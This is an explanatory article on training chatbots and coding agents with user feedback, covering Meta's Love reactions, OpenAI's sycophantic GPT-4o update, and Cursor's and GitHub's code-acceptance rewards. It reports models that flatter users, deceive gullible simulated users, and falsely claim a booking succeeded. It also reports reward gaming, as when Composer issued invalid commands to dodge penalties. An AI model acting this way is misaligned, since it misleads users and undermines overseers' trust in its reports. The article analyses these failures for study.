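| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points |
| Training on everyone's judgements | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |

Personal training scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than pooled training. It took little compute to run, since the descriptions took up 17 to 58 times as much of the prompt as the ten vectors. Both trained models wrote longer outputs and became more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. After correction for length, the personal model still had an advantage over the unchanged model, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage.

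The gain could be small because people want nearly the same thing, or because PRISM has few judgements per person and its outputs were too alike to reveal some differences in values. Repeating the experiment with training on Community Alignment would help to separate these explanations. People are also inconsistent. The model that a participant rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. GPT-4o simulates the participants too poorly to replace them. When shown the same conversations, it picked a person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

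Group policies need less data from each person. Lin and colleagues, for example, treat each language as a group with its own preferences. But language is a crude guide to values, since preferences varied widely within each country in the YouGov survey. Defining finer groups requires more personal information. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit choices and ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history.

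### Choosing the rule openly

When everyone must share one policy, someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every preference loss already contains a rule for this, so a developer who uses the standard loss has chosen a rule without stating it. In the example with A and B, majority rule selects A, while maximising the average benefit and minimising the largest loss to any group both select B.

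*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to prefer weighted averages of different groups' rewards. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's scores, but a weighted average gives the same best policy wherever the zero points are. A rule that protects the worst-off group requires someone to decide where to set them. The drawback of averaging is that the developer must know who belongs to which group and choose the weights.

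Some rules avoid picking a side by having the model ask what the user meant when a prompt is ambiguous, or refuse a request if any group of judges thinks it should. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AI judges in common benchmarks penalise models for doing this, because the judges pick a clear winner even when people are divided. A developer who adopts such a rule may therefore have to accept lower benchmark scores or remove the disputed prompts from the benchmark.

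## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

A company can avoid choosing a panel of judges by training on the reactions of everyone who uses its product. In practice, this gives the most weight to the users who react most often, and to what they like at that moment. Users may approve of a response that doesn't benefit them, such as praise for a bad business plan, and resent the advice that would have saved the plan. Training on star ratings produced no measurable improvement in eBay's translation system, but training on user reactions has changed chatbots' behavior considerably.

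### Meta's Love reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold an output to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of outputs get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers say they chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were a better sign that a user would come back. When the share of outputs with a heart on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot probably both react and return more.

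The researchers assembled a million conversations, 100,000 of which ended in an output with a heart. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 of these. Raising the share to 10% inflates the predictions, so a predicted 10% chance of a heart corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%, but it should barely change how outputs are ranked. Every output without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user liked it.

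Meta used these records to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the chance that an output would get a heart. Given one output with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Meta then used the model to score the outputs of ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in users' reaction rates, so Meta could predict before a release whether hearts would rise or fall.

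However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate once a policy trains against them. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fail under that kind of training. Meta's researchers also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual outputs from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals low scores.

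The policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, wrote four outputs for each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. The hearts were one of three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on annotators' preference pairs. Meta kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight for hearts, and tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts each.

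| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe outputs on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Outputs that contain "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million outputs instead of 1,000. The 9.7% figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

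Meta's researchers describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for scores without a natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's output about 56% of the time.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users had already been giving them often. The outputs became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

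The policy also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and outputs with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The aggressive version overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The word "bye" explains little of the gain. If outputs containing it were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the increase must have another cause, such as the warmer tone, so removing the goodbyes would not undo the main change. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only for outputs that also score high on helpfulness, but left this to later work.

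### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

From Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

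The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, but it also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and included newer data. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that each change had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

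A small change in weights can be enough for this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid output 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid output leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering one leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

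OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

The trouble may also have begun earlier. According to a New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The new ratings were also not the first use of users' approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two outputs, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day (quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct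 OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*). Prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Training on annotators' judgements can also produce sycophancy, so the April ratings were at most one of several sources.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. The offline tests looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In the live test, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two outputs and patterns of use, which largely measure the same approval that training had rewarded. A model trained to please users will pass such a test, and Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same problem with annotators.

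Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of users' reactions. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the New York Times investigation, as printed in Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said users of this version were more likely to come back daily. Return rates had by then become a key measure of success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

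OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It did not give up training on users' reactions. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo. Tangermann takes this as a return to chasing engagement, but it could also mean using those signals more carefully.

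Users can remain attached to a model when a more capable one replaces it. Many users protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, although the newsletter Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing. The protests are good evidence that these users approved of GPT-4o, but they don't settle whether it was good for them.

### Simulated users who are easy to influence

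*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a model might go to win approval, using language models in place of users. In each round, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked to the simulated users, who gave some outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO. They repeated this process in four settings, each time until the reward stopped rising.

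| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error, which users could not see | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after choosing the harmful option | To leave out the risks |
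| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had already been safety-trained and behaved well in nearly all cases, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that most users preferred honest advice and only 2% could be won over by encouragement. The policy's background text contained hints about which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and to treat the rest properly.

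Even if few users reward encouragement over honest advice, a policy can learn to encourage them, because it can write different outputs for different prompts. If 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement and the rest reward honest advice, giving honest advice to everyone pleases 980 users, and encouraging everyone pleases 20. Encouraging only the 20 pleases all 1,000, and this remains the best strategy however few such users there are. A policy judged by paid annotators usually has no information about the individual judge, so it gains only from tricks that work on the average annotator.

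Fresh feedback doesn't solve this problem either. The users themselves rewarded the wrong outputs, so each round of training reinforced them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about success, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model scored no differently on the public tests than it had before training.

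The simulation shows what a policy can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people give it. The researchers' prompts shaped the simulated users' reactions, and the background text probably revealed a user's character more plainly than an ordinary chat does. The effect persisted, however, when that text no longer called users gullible. Williams and colleagues also consider the advice setting unrealistic, because the harmful choice led to a good experience. They did not test real users, partly because doing so might be unethical. Meta's live test confirms that approval can shift a policy towards emotional conversations, but Meta reports the results by topic, not by how easily a user is influenced.

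### Accepted and rejected code

A programmer who accepts a code suggestion also approves of it, but soon has to make the code work. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and inserts it if the programmer presses the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

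0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size, among other things.) Within two hours, Cursor can send a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step, which keeps the data on-policy.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, rejecting 49 instead of 70. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions, which a chatbot trained only on hearts gets no reward for.

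Acceptance is still an imperfect signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so good code may be counted as rejected while the programmer is still reading it. GitHub originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. A newer model raised that number by 20%. Quantity was also a flawed measure, because an early round of reinforcement learning had favoured long suggestions padded with comments, which GitHub then penalised.

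*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor extended its approach to its agent Composer, which edits files and runs commands. The reward comes from users' reactions and from what happens to the edits, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

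Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor at first discarded records with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor then started counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

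Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done complain. This is plausible for a coding agent that stops editing, but less convincing for ChatGPT in April 2025, when the users in the live test liked the fault.

### What makes a signal safer to optimise?

Feedback collected quickly keeps the data on-policy, but it can record only immediate effects. Users give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice, whereas code that is still in place later has survived some use. A later signal is more useful only if it depends on the quality of the response. Users' daily return rate, for example, rose with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because flattery also gives users a reason to return. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the same weakness if satisfaction still means approval.

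The effect of training on approval also depends on whether anything besides the user's opinion can show that an output was wrong. Running code can reveal errors, and in the booking experiment, checking the airline's records would have exposed the lie. Automatic checks can also miss problems. Cursor rewarded a later model, Composer 2.5, for rebuilding deleted features until the tests passed, and this too led to unexpected reward hacking. Developers can add a missing test for code, but there is no agreed test for much personal advice.

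The person rating a response should also be the one who suffers from its mistakes, and soon enough to notice. A programmer who accepts faulty code usually has to repair it, which is a good reason to reject the next faulty suggestion. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to take drugs is harmed too, but only after giving the thumbs-up, and the rating is never corrected. Other mistakes harm people who gave no rating. A security flaw may harm a program's customers long after the programmer has accepted the code, so even a programmer's approval is a more reliable signal for visible bugs than for hidden ones.

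A developer can leave user approval out of training and use it only to choose between finished models. For Copilot's suggestions of the next edit, GitHub trains with an AI grader, then measures in live tests how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. Nearly thirty candidates failed to beat the existing model in the summer of 2025. The version released in November raised the acceptance rate by 26.5% but showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, so programmers accepted between 4% and 5% fewer suggestions for the same number of requests. Choosing between models optimizes for approval less strongly than training on every reaction, but it still favours whatever users approve of. OpenAI relied on this kind of test when it decided to release its April update.
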